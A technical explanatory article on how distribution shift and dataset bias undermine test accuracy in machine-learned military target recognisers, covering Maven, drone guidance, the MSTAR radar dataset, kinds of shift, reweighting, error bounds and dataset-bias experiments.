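# Distribution shift and dataset bias in machine-learned targeting systems

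## What a learned targeting system is and what its test score means

A learned targeting system is a military system that uses a model fitted to data to help find, identify or select targets, whether or not a person approves the strike. To fit the model, engineers collect thousands of images labelled with the correct answers, rather than writing down what a tank looks like. A program then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels. The part of the system that assigns a sensor image, or a piece of one, to a class such as "tank" or "truck" is the target recogniser. The field that builds recognisers, automatic target recognition (ATR), is several decades old.

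Developers test a recogniser on images they held out of training, and usually report the result as a single number, such as 99% correct. Two problems can make that number a poor guide to how the recogniser will perform in war. Distribution shift is any difference between the process that produced the training data and the process that supplies inputs when the system is in use. Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the population it is meant to represent.

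### Three kinds of system

The smallest systems run on the weapon itself. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a cheap Ukrainian drone with an onboard computer that takes control for the last 500 metres of the flight. Dozens of Ukrainian units already fly it. Such a system takes in camera frames and outputs an object's position in the frame and steering based on that position. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company behind the drone, told NPR that the technology can navigate, choose a target or fly toward a target without a human. Flying toward an object that the pilot has picked requires tracking the same patch of pixels from frame to frame, while choosing a target requires a recogniser to identify the object.

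Image-analysis and planning platforms are used at headquarters. The best-known is the US Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme founded in 2017. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Project Maven has its own target recognisers, and that the Smart System is separate software, built by the data company Palantir, that takes in the recognisers' detections along with much other data. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources, including drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals. A possible target appears on the analyst's screen inside a yellow box. The analyst can confirm or reject the label, use a ranked list of ways to strike the target to compare the aircraft and weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack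 from the same screen.

Use of the Maven Smart System has grown quickly. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) takes its user count from a Pentagon official, and *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes a licence that opened the system to every Marine Corps command in October 2026. According to Terrill, Defense Department officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war in Iran. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The last two figures measure speed and labour saved, and none of the figures is an error rate. CSIS also says the platform speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but gives no figure to support this.

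A system that scores people takes as input a database with one row per person, recording details such as calls, places visited and contacts. It gives each person a number, typically an estimate of how closely their row resembles those of known members of an armed group. The important difference from a vehicle recogniser is that the training labels are harder to verify. Someone can inspect a tank to confirm that it is a T-72, but a label saying that a man belongs to an armed group is an intelligence service's judgement, and a model fitted to such judgements reproduces the mistaken ones too. The public test sets described below contain only vehicles, so experiments on them apply to systems that score people by analogy at best.

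In *Digital Targeting*, King (2024) argues that armed forces have used AI mainly to process data for targeting and that scholars have paid too much attention to autonomous weapons. He bases this on American, British and NATO policy documents and on cases such as the US Army corps that helped Ukraine locate Russian targets in 2022. The spread of Maven fits his account better than Ukraine's use of drones does, though most of the growth in drone use came after he wrote.

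### One recogniser, from the field to the test

Much of the open research on recognising military vehicles uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms images of the ground by day or night and through cloud. An aircraft sends out pulses as it flies and records the echoes, and software combines the echoes from many points along the path as if one very long antenna had received them. Bright pixels mark strong echoes, which come from corners and flat metal plates. The vehicle casts a dark shadow behind it, where the beam cannot reach. How a given vehicle looks depends largely on the azimuth, which is the side facing the radar, and the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar looks down. In their survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020) rate SAR above cameras for range and for work at night. They list its disadvantages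 as the cost, size and power draw of the equipment, and that a radar gives away its own position.

The standard test set for SAR recognisers is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which two US military research bodies, the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, collected and released in the 1990s. Its usual version has ten vehicles: two tanks, four armoured troop carriers and scout vehicles, a self-propelled howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. Each image, or "chip", is 128 by 128 pixels with one vehicle at its centre, and the chips show each vehicle from all around in steps of about one degree. The project used three grassland sites, but *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of the public images come from just one of them. Labelling was simple because the inventory identifies nearly every vehicle by serial number,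 so nobody had to work out from a radar image which vehicle it showed.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern recogniser on this data, which is split into three sets. There are 3,671 chips taken at a depression angle of 17°. The model learns from nine tenths of these, the training set. The remaining tenth is held out of training as a validation set, which the developer uses to make choices while building the model. The test set is the 3,203 chips taken at 15°.

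The model was ConvNeXt-Small, an image network whose internal numbers, its weights, already came from practice on ordinary photographs. For each chip it computes ten raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$, one per vehicle, and a standard formula turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{z_j}}$$

The model's answer is the class with the largest $p_k$, and that value is its confidence. During training, a program computes a penalty from the $p_k$ of the correct class, usually $-\ln p_k$. The penalty is 0.01 if that $p_k$ is 0.99, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. The program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty and moves on to the next batch of 128 chips. Shaya ran through the training set 30 times and kept the version with the best accuracy on the validation set.

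The validation score of the best of 30 versions overstates its accuracy, because that version scored highest partly by luck. Shaya therefore used a separate test set, once for each result. Accuracy on the test set was 99.1%, averaged over three training runs that differed only in their random seed.

A field that shares one test set uses it many times, even if each researcher uses it only once. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the studies of SAR target recognition still rely on MSTAR, and the methods that get published are partly the ones that happened to do well on its test images. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list this among MSTAR's flaws, noting that everybody knows the test images in advance. They also found more than 17 variants of the standard test in the literature and more than 33 of the harder ones, so two papers that both report "accuracy on MSTAR" may not have run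 the same test.

### What the measures count

Accuracy is the share of all test images that the model labels correctly. Every mistake lowers it by the same amount, so calling a T-72 tank a T-62 counts as much as calling a truck a T-72, though the consequences would hardly be the same. Researchers therefore also report a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted one, that shows which vehicles the model mixes up.

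Other measures assess one class at a time. Suppose that 10,000 vehicles pass along a road and 100 of them are tanks. A recogniser raises 189 tank alarms, 90 for tanks and 99 for something else.

- Recall is the share of real tanks that the recogniser finds: 90 out of 100, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of other vehicles that it wrongly calls tanks: 99 out of 9,900, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 90 out of 189, or about 48%.

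The recogniser made 109 mistakes on the 10,000 vehicles on this road, so its accuracy is 98.9%, yet more than half of its alarms are false. Tanks are so rare there that even a small error rate on ordinary traffic produces more false alarms (99) than correct ones (90). A commander worried about missing tanks will look at recall, but the false-positive rate is what matters to the people in the other 9,900 vehicles. MSTAR's standard test cannot be used to measure that rate for civilian traffic, because every chip in it shows one of the ten vehicles, and none shows a family car or an empty field.

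A developer can trade precision against recall by changing how confident the system must be to raise an alarm. Requiring a confidence above 0.95 usually raises precision and lowers recall. This works only to the extent that the confidence is reliable, and the formula above does not guarantee that answers given with 95% confidence are right 95 times in 100.

### The assumption behind the score

What entitles anyone to move from a test score to an expectation about the field? The usual argument is statistical. Call the process that produced the training data, with its particular mix of vehicles, places, angles and sensors, the training distribution $P$. A model $f$ has some true accuracy under $P$, namely the probability that its answer $f(x)$ equals the correct label $y$ for an image drawn at random:

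$$A_P = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[f(x)=y\right]$$

Nobody can observe $A_P$ directly, but if the $n$ test images are independent draws from $P$, the share that the model gets right is an unbiased estimate of it, with a standard error of $\sqrt{A_P(1-A_P)/n}$. A commander wants to know $A_Q$, the accuracy on images from the deployment distribution $Q$. Anyone who uses the test score to forecast $A_Q$ is assuming, even if they don't say so, that test images and field images are drawn independently from the same distribution.

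The MSTAR accuracy of 0.991 on 3,203 images has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.991 \times 0.009 / 3203} \approx 0.0017$. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 0.3 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 98.8% to 99.4%. (The "±0.1" that Shaya prints next to the score is the spread between the three training runs.) The 0.3-point margin covers only the chance error in drawing these 3,203 images rather than another 3,203 from the same process. A hundred times as many images from the same grass would shrink the margin to about 0.03 points, but the developer would know no more about the system's accuracy in a different place or with a different radar.

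The margin of 0.3 points is too narrow even for performance on MSTAR, because the chips are not independent. Shaya notes that images of the same vehicle at neighbouring azimuths are near-duplicates. If, for illustration, every ten neighbouring chips carried only as much information as one, the margin would be about one point.

The small number of vehicles is a more serious limit. The 3,671 training and 3,203 test chips that Shaya used match the totals in Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf's inventory, which lists 14 individual vehicles, each of which appears in both sets. Eight of the ten classes have only one vehicle. A correct answer of "T-62" in the test therefore means that the model recognised the one T-62 it had trained on, from an angle two degrees lower. That difference technically breaks the same-distribution assumption, and the recogniser coped with it, but it is very small compared with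 switching to another T-62 in another country, with different stowage on the hull and mud on the tracks. Ordinary weather can also be a bigger change than two degrees. Maven's recognisers reportedly identified tanks about 60% of the time and 30% in snow. These are Bloomberg figures cited by York (2024) in *NYT*, a Kyiv Independent article.

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR so that the images would not all come from a single field. A drone-borne radar imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to heavy trucks, in five scenes (city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil) and at four depression angles (15°, 30°, 45° and 60°). It used two frequency bands and four polarisations (combinations of the orientations in which the radar sends and receives its waves). Only 11 of the 40 types appear in the woodland and on the bare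 soil. Eight people spent six months on the flights, and 14 labellers and two inspectors took about four months more to draw boxes round the vehicles, using ordinary photographs and records of each vehicle's position. The paper reports 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this total counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems, and that the release holds 97,375 separate chips in the format most of the tests use.

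The dataset comes with standard and extended tests. The main standard test uses a random 70% of the chips for training and 30% for testing, and the best network scored 96.4% on it. This split probably inflates the models' scores too. Each view of a vehicle yields four chips, one per polarisation, so if the chips were split individually, as the description suggests, nearly every test chip has another chip from the same view in the training set. In the extended tests, Liu and colleagues deliberately break the same-distribution assumption by changing the scene, the depression angle, the azimuth, the band or the polarisation between training and test. The scene test, for example, trains a model on 19,584 chips from sandstone and bare soil and tests it on 77,791 from the city, the factory and the woodland.

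## Distribution shift and its kinds

In their scene test, Liu and colleagues chose how the test data differed from the training data, but an army using a recogniser in war cannot control that difference. Snow may fall, the enemy may withdraw its tanks, or a vehicle that nobody has photographed may appear. These changes cause different errors and need different remedies, so statisticians divide distribution shift into kinds.

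Let $p(x,y)$ be the probability of image $x$ with correct label $y$ under the training distribution $P$, and $q(x,y)$ the same probability under the deployment distribution $Q$. Distribution shift means that $p(x,y) \neq q(x,y)$ for some images and labels. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu et al., 2023) uses the same definition. Read literally, it covers every deployment, because no two places produce exactly the same images. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald et al., 2024), a study done for the US Air Force on malware and network intrusions, reserves the term for data that differ "appreciably" from the training and test data.

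### Four kinds of shift

The joint probability can be split in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often an image occurs, and $p(y\mid x)$ is how likely each label is for a given image. On the right, $p(y)$ is how common a class is, and $p(x\mid y)$ describes what its members look like.

Covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input) changes how often images occur but not the correct label for any of them:

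$$q(x) \neq p(x), \qquad q(y\mid x) = p(y\mid x)$$

A recogniser trained on summer pictures and used after snowfall faces covariate shift. Snow doesn't change the correct label for a picture of a tank, but the model makes more mistakes because it learned only an approximation of the correct rule, fitted to pictures without white backgrounds. Maven's reported trouble with tanks in snow fits this description, though the mix of vehicles may have changed as well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists other causes, including a blurred camera, a worn mounting that adds vibration, and more fog than the designers expected. Covariate shift can also raise accuracy if the model encounters more of the images it handles well.

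Label shift changes how common the classes are but not what their members look like:

$$q(y) \neq p(y), \qquad q(x\mid y) = p(x\mid y)$$

Label shift occurs when the proportions of the classes change but the appearance of each class does not. For example, if armour withdraws from a front and civilian traffic returns, there are fewer real targets among the vehicles in view, though each tank and lorry looks the same as before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, argue that the label shift assumption suits tasks in which the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms and an object causes an image.

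Concept shift changes the correct label for the same image:

$$q(y\mid x) \neq p(y\mid x)$$

Suppose that a militia drives one model of truck, and analysts label pictures of it "hostile". The militia then sells its trucks to an aid agency. New pictures may look identical to the old ones, but the label "hostile" is now wrong, and adding more pictures from before the sale would not help. A recogniser that outputs only the model of truck would still be right, because the error arises when the system infers from a vehicle's type that it is a target. Labels that record a vehicle's type, like those in MSTAR, are therefore much less exposed to concept shift than labels that record whose side somebody is on. Systems that score people learn from the latter kind of label.

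A new-class input belongs to a class $y^*$ that the training data do not contain:

$$p(y^*) = 0, \qquad q(y^*) > 0$$

If a recogniser with MSTAR's ten classes receives an image of an eleventh type of vehicle, its ten confidence scores still add up to one. It will misclassify the vehicle as one of the ten unless the developers add a way to reject unfamiliar inputs.

### How label shift changes precision

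Label shift can ruin a system's alarms without making the model any worse at telling targets from other objects. Take a recogniser with a recall $r$ of 90% and a false-positive rate $f$ of 5%. Lipton and colleagues prove that neither figure changes under label shift. The model's answer $\hat{y}$ depends on the true class only through the image, and the images of each class are distributed as before, so $q(\hat{y}\mid y) = p(\hat{y}\mid y)$. Precision also depends on the share of targets among all objects, $\pi$:

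$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

For 10,000 objects, the formula gives these results:

| Targets | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (one in two) | 4,500 | 250 | 94.7% | 92.5% |
| 100 (one in a hundred) | 90 | 495 | 15.4% | 95.0% |

The model is the same in both rows. Its accuracy even rises slightly, because it misclassifies 5% of non-targets and 10% of targets, and nearly every object is now a non-target. When fewer than one in 19 objects are targets, most alarms are false.

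The model's reported confidence also becomes wrong when targets become rarer. Suppose that half the training objects were targets, and that on such data the model was right 95% of the time when it reported 95% confidence, which is odds of 19 to 1. Where only one object in a hundred is a target, the odds fall by a factor of 99, to 19 to 99, or a probability of 16%. An operator who wants to be 95% sure would have to wait for a reported confidence of 99.95%.

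This correction requires the new share of targets, which Lipton and colleagues estimate without any labels from the field. With two classes, the share of objects that set off an alarm is $a = \pi r + (1-\pi) f$, and therefore

$$\pi = \frac{a - f}{r - f}$$

The second row of the table has 585 alarms, so $a$ is 5.85% and the estimate is $(5.85-5)/(90-5)$, or 1%, which is correct. With 10,000 objects, chance alone would move the estimate by about half a percentage point either way. The method needs training examples of every class that occurs in the field, and it is valid only if label shift is the only change.

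### Hard cases

Two shifts at once break that last assumption. Suppose the armour withdraws in the same week that snow cuts recall to 60% and doubles the false-positive rate to 10%. Snow alone, with half the objects still targets, would lower precision from 94.7% to 85.7%. With the withdrawal as well, precision falls to 5.7%, with 60 correct alarms and 990 false ones. The estimate based on those 1,050 alarms puts the target share at 6.5% when the true share is 1%, so an officer watching the figures might conclude that much of the armour was still there. Researchers have proposed looser assumptions for such mixtures. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyses one that covers covariate and label shift together, and notes that meaningful prediction is not feasible without some assumption about the shift.

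Even without distribution shift, a system can mistake civilians for fighters when both drive pick-up trucks. Suppose that fighters drive 100 vehicles in an area, 60 of them pick-ups, and civilians drive 400, 40 of them pick-ups. A system that flags every pick-up finds 60% of the fighters' vehicles, and 40% of its alarms are false. If nothing in the images distinguishes the fighters' pick-ups from the civilians', a better recogniser cannot reduce that 40%.

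Now suppose that 90 of the fighters' vehicles leave, and 6 of the remaining 10 are pick-ups. Precision drops to 6 out of 46, or 13%, while recall stays at 60%. This is label shift. Suppose instead that all 100 vehicles stay but the fighters swap 54 of their pick-ups for vans. Precision again drops to 13%, but recall falls to 6% because the fighters' vehicles now look different. In both cases the probability that a pick-up belongs to a fighter falls from 60% to 13%, so both satisfy the formula for concept shift. It makes sense to reserve that name for changes in $p(y\mid x)$ that a change in class frequencies cannot explain, such as the swap. The distinction matters in practice because the system misses 4 of the fighters' vehicles after the withdrawal but 94 after the swap.

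The shift caused by armour cages is harder to classify. Suppose that crews weld metal cages over their turrets to stop drones, and that the training set contains no caged tanks. Covariate shift requires $q(y\mid x) = p(y\mid x)$, where $p(y\mid x)$ is the share of tanks among training images that look like $x$. No training images look like a caged tank, so this share is undefined (zero divided by zero). Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual measure of concept shift can take any value when field inputs fall outside the range of the training data. The change looks like covariate shift because people would still call the caged vehicle a tank, but that label depends on how people use the word and cannot be established by calculation on the training images.

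Chen and Xia propose a different measure, which matches field inputs with training inputs, mostly nearby ones, and compares their labels. It gives a definite answer even where the two sets do not overlap, but the answer depends on how the analyst measures distance between images. If distance is measured pixel by pixel, a caged tank might be closest to a garden shed. Estimating the measure also requires labelled images from the field. If the cage grows until the tank looks exactly like a shed, an image that was labelled "shed" in training should be labelled "tank" in the field, and the shift for that image really is concept shift. The kind of shift can therefore depend on how much the sensor can still detect, as well as on what the crew did, possibly to fool the recogniser.

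### Differences in terminology

Authors do not agree on these names. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* lists "population drift" as another term for covariate shift, and "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as other terms for label shift. The "target" in "target shift" is the quantity a model predicts, not a military target.

Sources also differ in what they mean by the same term. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines label shift as a change in $p(y)$ while $p(y\mid x)$ stays fixed. With $p(y\mid x)$ fixed, $p(y)$ can change only if the inputs change, so this definition describes a case of covariate shift. Hodge and colleagues give the same formula for label shift as Lipton and colleagues, but illustrate it with a newly added class. The formula can't describe that example, because training data without a class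 don't show what its members look like. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) puts new classes under "concept" or "semantic" shift, and gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is shown a fox.

A contractor who promises a recogniser "robust to label shift" could mean that it copes with changed proportions of the vehicle types in its training data, or with types that were absent from that data. A buyer can find out which by asking for the formula that defines the shift.

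### Importance weighting

If engineers know how the field differs from the training data, they can partly compensate by counting some training images more than others. Importance weighting gives each image the weight

$$w(x,y) = \frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}$$

which is how many times more common such an image is in the field than in training. If $\ell$ is the penalty for a mistake, the weighted average over the training distribution equals the plain average in the field, because $p$ cancels:

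$$\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell] = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\,\ell = \sum_{x,y} q(x,y)\,\ell = \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$$

Suppose that 80% of the training images show grass and 20% show snow, and that the field has the opposite mix. A grass image gets a weight of 0.25 and a snow image a weight of 4. If the model errs on 2% of grass images and 20% of snow images, its unweighted error on data like the training set is 5.6%. Its weighted error is 16.4%, which correctly predicts its error in the field. Engineers can also train the model on the weighted penalty, so that mistakes on snow images count more.

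If the training data contains no snow images, the weight for a snow image becomes 0.8 divided by zero, and there is no snow image to apply it to. Each grass image has a weight of 0.2, so the calculation gives an error of 0.4%. If the model still gets 20% of snow images wrong, its true error is 16.4%. Rescaling the weights so that they average one gives 2%, which is the error on grass. Fang and colleagues prove that, for the usual training penalties, the weighted average is always too low when the field contains inputs that the training distribution never produces. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the medical example of a dataset with no women, which no reweighting can repair.

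A handful of snow images would not help much either. Suppose that 4 of 4,000 training images show snow. Each gets a weight of 800, so these four images carry 80% of the total weight. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is then about 6, meaning the 4,000 weighted images are roughly as informative as six unweighted ones. *Mandoline* (2021) describes the same effect in a synthetic experiment, where the few training examples inside the range of the field data received very high weights.

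Fang and colleagues propose a fix that uses a small labelled sample from the field. Their method splits the sample into inputs that resemble the training data and inputs that do not. It uses the first group to set the weights on the training examples and adds the second group to the training data. In a synthetic demonstration, the training data covered two squares of a two-by-two grid and the test data covered all four. Their method did well with one labelled point per square, while ordinary weighting failed completely. Pictures of tanks are far more complicated than points in a square, and the method needs a labelled field sample, which does not exist for a war that has not started.

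Reweighting can also make a model worse. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) construct pairs of tasks that look identical to an engineer who has labelled training data and unlabelled field data. Reweighting greatly improves the model on one task in each pair and badly damages it on the other. Even if the engineer assumes covariate shift, they still cannot tell which of the two tasks they face, and Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) point out in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* that nobody can verify that assumption statistically.

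### A bound on the error in the field

Even if engineers cannot correct for a shift, they might hope to limit the harm it can do. The best-known result of this sort comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers models that choose between two labels, such as "target" and "not a target". For any model $h$ in a family of models $H$,

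$$\varepsilon_Q(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P,Q) + \lambda$$

The left-hand side is the error in the field, which machine-learning researchers call the "target error". The term $\varepsilon_P(h)$, which they call the "source error", is the error on data like the training data, and an ordinary test estimates it.

The divergence $d(P,Q)$ measures how differently the two sets of images can make models behave:

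$$d(P,Q) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in H} \left| \Pr_P[h(x) \neq h'(x)] - \Pr_Q[h(x) \neq h'(x)] \right|$$

Computing it means finding the two models in the family whose rate of disagreement changes most between training and field, then doubling that change. It ranges from 0 to 2 and requires no labels. The last term, $\lambda$, is the best joint error, the smallest sum of training error and field error that any single model in the family achieves.

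The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the model that achieves this best joint error. Where the two agree in the field, $h$ is wrong only if $h^*$ is wrong. The field error of $h$ is therefore at most the field error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree there. By the definition of $d$, that rate exceeds their disagreement on training data by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$. And two models can disagree on a training image only if at least one of them is wrong about it, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their training errors. Adding these up gives the bound. With a training error of 1%, a divergence of 0.2 and a joint error of 3%, it guarantees a field error of at most 14%. (When engineers estimate $d$ from samples, a further term for sampling error comes in.)

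The snow increases the divergence term of the bound, while the aid trucks increase $\lambda$. If the family of models is flexible enough to tell snow scenes from grass scenes perfectly, and the training data contain only grass and the field only snow, the divergence reaches 2. The bound then exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. With the trucks, the images may not change at all, in which case the divergence is zero. Yet if the trucks make up 20% of the images, any model must be wrong about them either before or after the sale, so $\lambda$ is at least 20%. Only labels from the field would reveal this, because the unlabelled images would look the same as before.

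Before a system reaches a new theatre, its developers have only the training error. They cannot estimate the divergence without field images or $\lambda$ without field labels, so the formula adds no assurance beyond their test score. They could assume that both terms are small, but that amounts to assuming that the field resembles the training data in the ways that matter. Ben-David and colleagues show that, without field labels, any algorithm needs both similar inputs and a model that works in both places, even under covariate shift.

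Even with field data, the bound is impractical for neural networks. Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 bounds of this general type and found none that came with a computed value for the whole expression. Most contain a term like $\lambda$ that nobody can estimate without field labels. The researchers then calculated four bounds on two image tasks, handwritten digits and X-rays, under favourable conditions in which the inputs overlapped and covariate shift held. In their standard form, all four bounds on the error exceeded 100%. Setting aside part of the training data to tighten the calculation brought some of them down to useful values, but this relies on the same overlap, which a new theatre may lack.

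Developers can instead train for the worst case within a chosen distance of the training data. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, analyse this approach and find that a larger distance covers more possible shifts but makes the model more conservative and can reduce its performance. Choosing the distance well requires some idea of how large the shift will be.

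A recogniser may still work in a new place. A bound above 100% is compatible with a field error of 2%, and a network trained on grass may cope well with snow. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner describe settings in which most of the data a learner needs can be unlabelled images from the field, which a reconnaissance drone could collect before any attack. But they also find that, even under strong assumptions, the amount of data required can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows.

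## Dataset bias in military data

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the population its makers want it to represent. It is a common cause of distribution shift. Because it comes from how people collected or labelled the data, it can exist on the first day of use, before the weather or the enemy changes.

Dataset bias and distribution shift can each occur without the other. If an army photographs a fair sample of the vehicles on a country's roads in May, its dataset represents those roads well, but a recogniser trained on it still faces shift when snow falls in December. Most of MSTAR's public images come from one grassland site, so they poorly represent how vehicles look around the world, but a recogniser trained on them would face almost no shift if it were used only at that site, on the same vehicles.

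Measuring bias directly is hard. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011), a landmark computer vision paper, points out that comparing a dataset with the real world requires a second dataset, which may be biased too. The paper adds that calling a dataset unbiased makes little sense without specifying the task.

"Bias" also has a social meaning, the unfair treatment of groups of people. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) distinguish the two meanings using the example of a dataset of indoor furniture, which is mostly free of social bias but represents the world very badly. Dataset bias can still lead to unfair treatment. If an intelligence service watches one ethnic group's districts more closely than others, its files will name more members of that group as suspected fighters, and a model trained on those files may give the group's civilians higher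 scores.

### Four kinds of dataset bias

Torralba and Efros divide dataset bias into selection, capture, label and negative-set bias. Military data are prone to all four.

Selection bias means that some members of the population are more likely than others to get into the dataset. An army can photograph its own tanks whenever it likes, but its images of an opponent's tanks are mostly of ones it has captured or bought, plus pictures taken from a distance. It probably has the fewest images of the newest models. Footage from earlier wars may be plentiful, but it shows the vehicles and landscapes of those wars. Secrecy reduces the supply further, because allies and contractors may not share their data, and it stops outsiders from checking what is missing. Surveillance is also uneven because drones fly where commanders expect the enemy, so there are few images of traffic in quiet areas.

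Capture bias arises from how people take the pictures, including both the device and the collector's preferences for viewpoint and lighting (Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues). Torralba and Efros found that the object is almost always in the centre of the picture, and that nearly all the mugs in a Google image search had their handles on the right. The vehicle is also in the centre of MSTAR's image chips. Military collections are often staged, with vehicles parked in known positions so that the aircraft can image each one from every side, whereas crews in a war park under trees and nets.

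Developers can reduce some capture bias by altering the images. If most mugs in a dataset have their handles on the right, for example, flipping half the images left to right balances the handle directions. Flipping needs more care with radar images, because swapping near and far would put a vehicle's shadow on the side facing the radar, where no real shadow can fall.

Label bias comes from poorly defined categories and from labellers who apply them differently. One person may label a picture "grass" and another label it "lawn", or they may give one name to objects that look quite different. A staged collection largely avoids this problem for vehicles, since someone can read the serial number. With footage from a war, an analyst has to judge from the image. An army may therefore have to choose between reliable labels and realistic images.

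Negative-set bias is bias in a dataset's examples of what is not a target. Torralba and Efros trained a car detector on each of six datasets and tested it twice on cars from its own dataset. The negative examples came from the same dataset in the first test and from all six combined in the second. Average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, was 16 to 20% lower in the second test for three of the detectors, apparently because they mistook some of the unfamiliar negatives for cars. In one case it fell from 67.6% to 53.8%. The detector trained on ImageNet, a large collection of web images, did slightly better in the second test, which Torralba and Efros attribute to the great variety of ImageNet's negative examples.

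"Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" (Torralba and Efros, 2011) warns that datasets may suffer if their makers collect only the things that interest them. The standard MSTAR test has this weakness because its radar images show ten types of vehicle but no family cars or empty fields. A developer who wants few false alarms in farming country needs pictures of tractors, grain lorries and water tanks, but an army has little reason to collect them until its system mistakes one of these objects for a target. Simulated images can fill some of these gaps, though they have biases of their own.

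### The dataset-naming experiments

Torralba and Efros also showed that datasets differ in ways that a program can detect. They took 1,000 images from each of 12 well-known datasets and trained a simple classifier to name the dataset an image came from. It was right on 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. The classifier could also tell datasets apart when every image showed the same kind of object. On pictures of cars cropped from five datasets, it scored 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. One dataset favoured side views and another had many racing cars.

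Liu and He repeated the experiment with three much larger datasets, whose makers had tried to cover the visual world broadly. One has 100 million pictures from Flickr, and the other two have 12 million and a billion captioned images from the web. Liu and He trained a neural network on a million images from each dataset and tested it on 10,000 others from each. The network matched 84.7% of the test images to the right dataset, while guessing would match 33.3%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

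As a control, Liu and He drew three sets at random from a single dataset. When there were few enough training images, the network could memorise which set each one belonged to, but it did no better than guessing on new images. Its success on the real datasets therefore reflects actual differences between them.

Researchers dispute what those differences are. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and changed the colours, and accuracy stayed above 75%. They concluded that the network was using more than technical traces such as compression. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, disagree. They noticed that the three datasets contain images of different original sizes, and that resizing them to a common size leaves faint traces. They then took networks trained to identify which dataset an image came from and tested them on 1,000 computer-generated textures with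 no content, in a size common in one of the datasets. The networks assigned 75 to 83% of the textures to that dataset.

Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to measure differences in content alone. They used DINOv2, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers meant to describe what it shows, and had a program sort the images into three groups by these numbers, without using the dataset labels. The groups matched the datasets for only 47% of the images, and Saleknia and Sabokrou concluded that the datasets hardly differ in content.

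The texture test shows that networks use traces of image size when they have no other cues. The grouping test is weaker evidence, because a program that sorts pictures by their largest differences may separate people from landscapes rather than one dataset from another, even if one dataset has twice as many landscapes. When Saleknia and Sabokrou trained a simple classifier on the same DINOv2 numbers, with the dataset names as labels, it scored 67%. Either the datasets differ in content more than the grouping suggests, or the numbers still contain the technical traces that the method was supposed to remove.

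Neither experiment shows that the differences do any harm. Torralba and Efros tested for harm by training programs to pick out images containing cars, each on one dataset, and testing them on six. Average precision was 53.4% on the dataset a program was trained on and 27.5% on the others. Every test had 50 images with a car and 1,000 without, so label shift cannot explain the drop. Neural networks have since replaced the methods these programs used, but Liu and He found a similar pattern in modern networks trained to represent images without labels. Each network did best on the dataset it was trained on. A network trained on the same total number of images, drawn from a mixture of six datasets, had the best average result.

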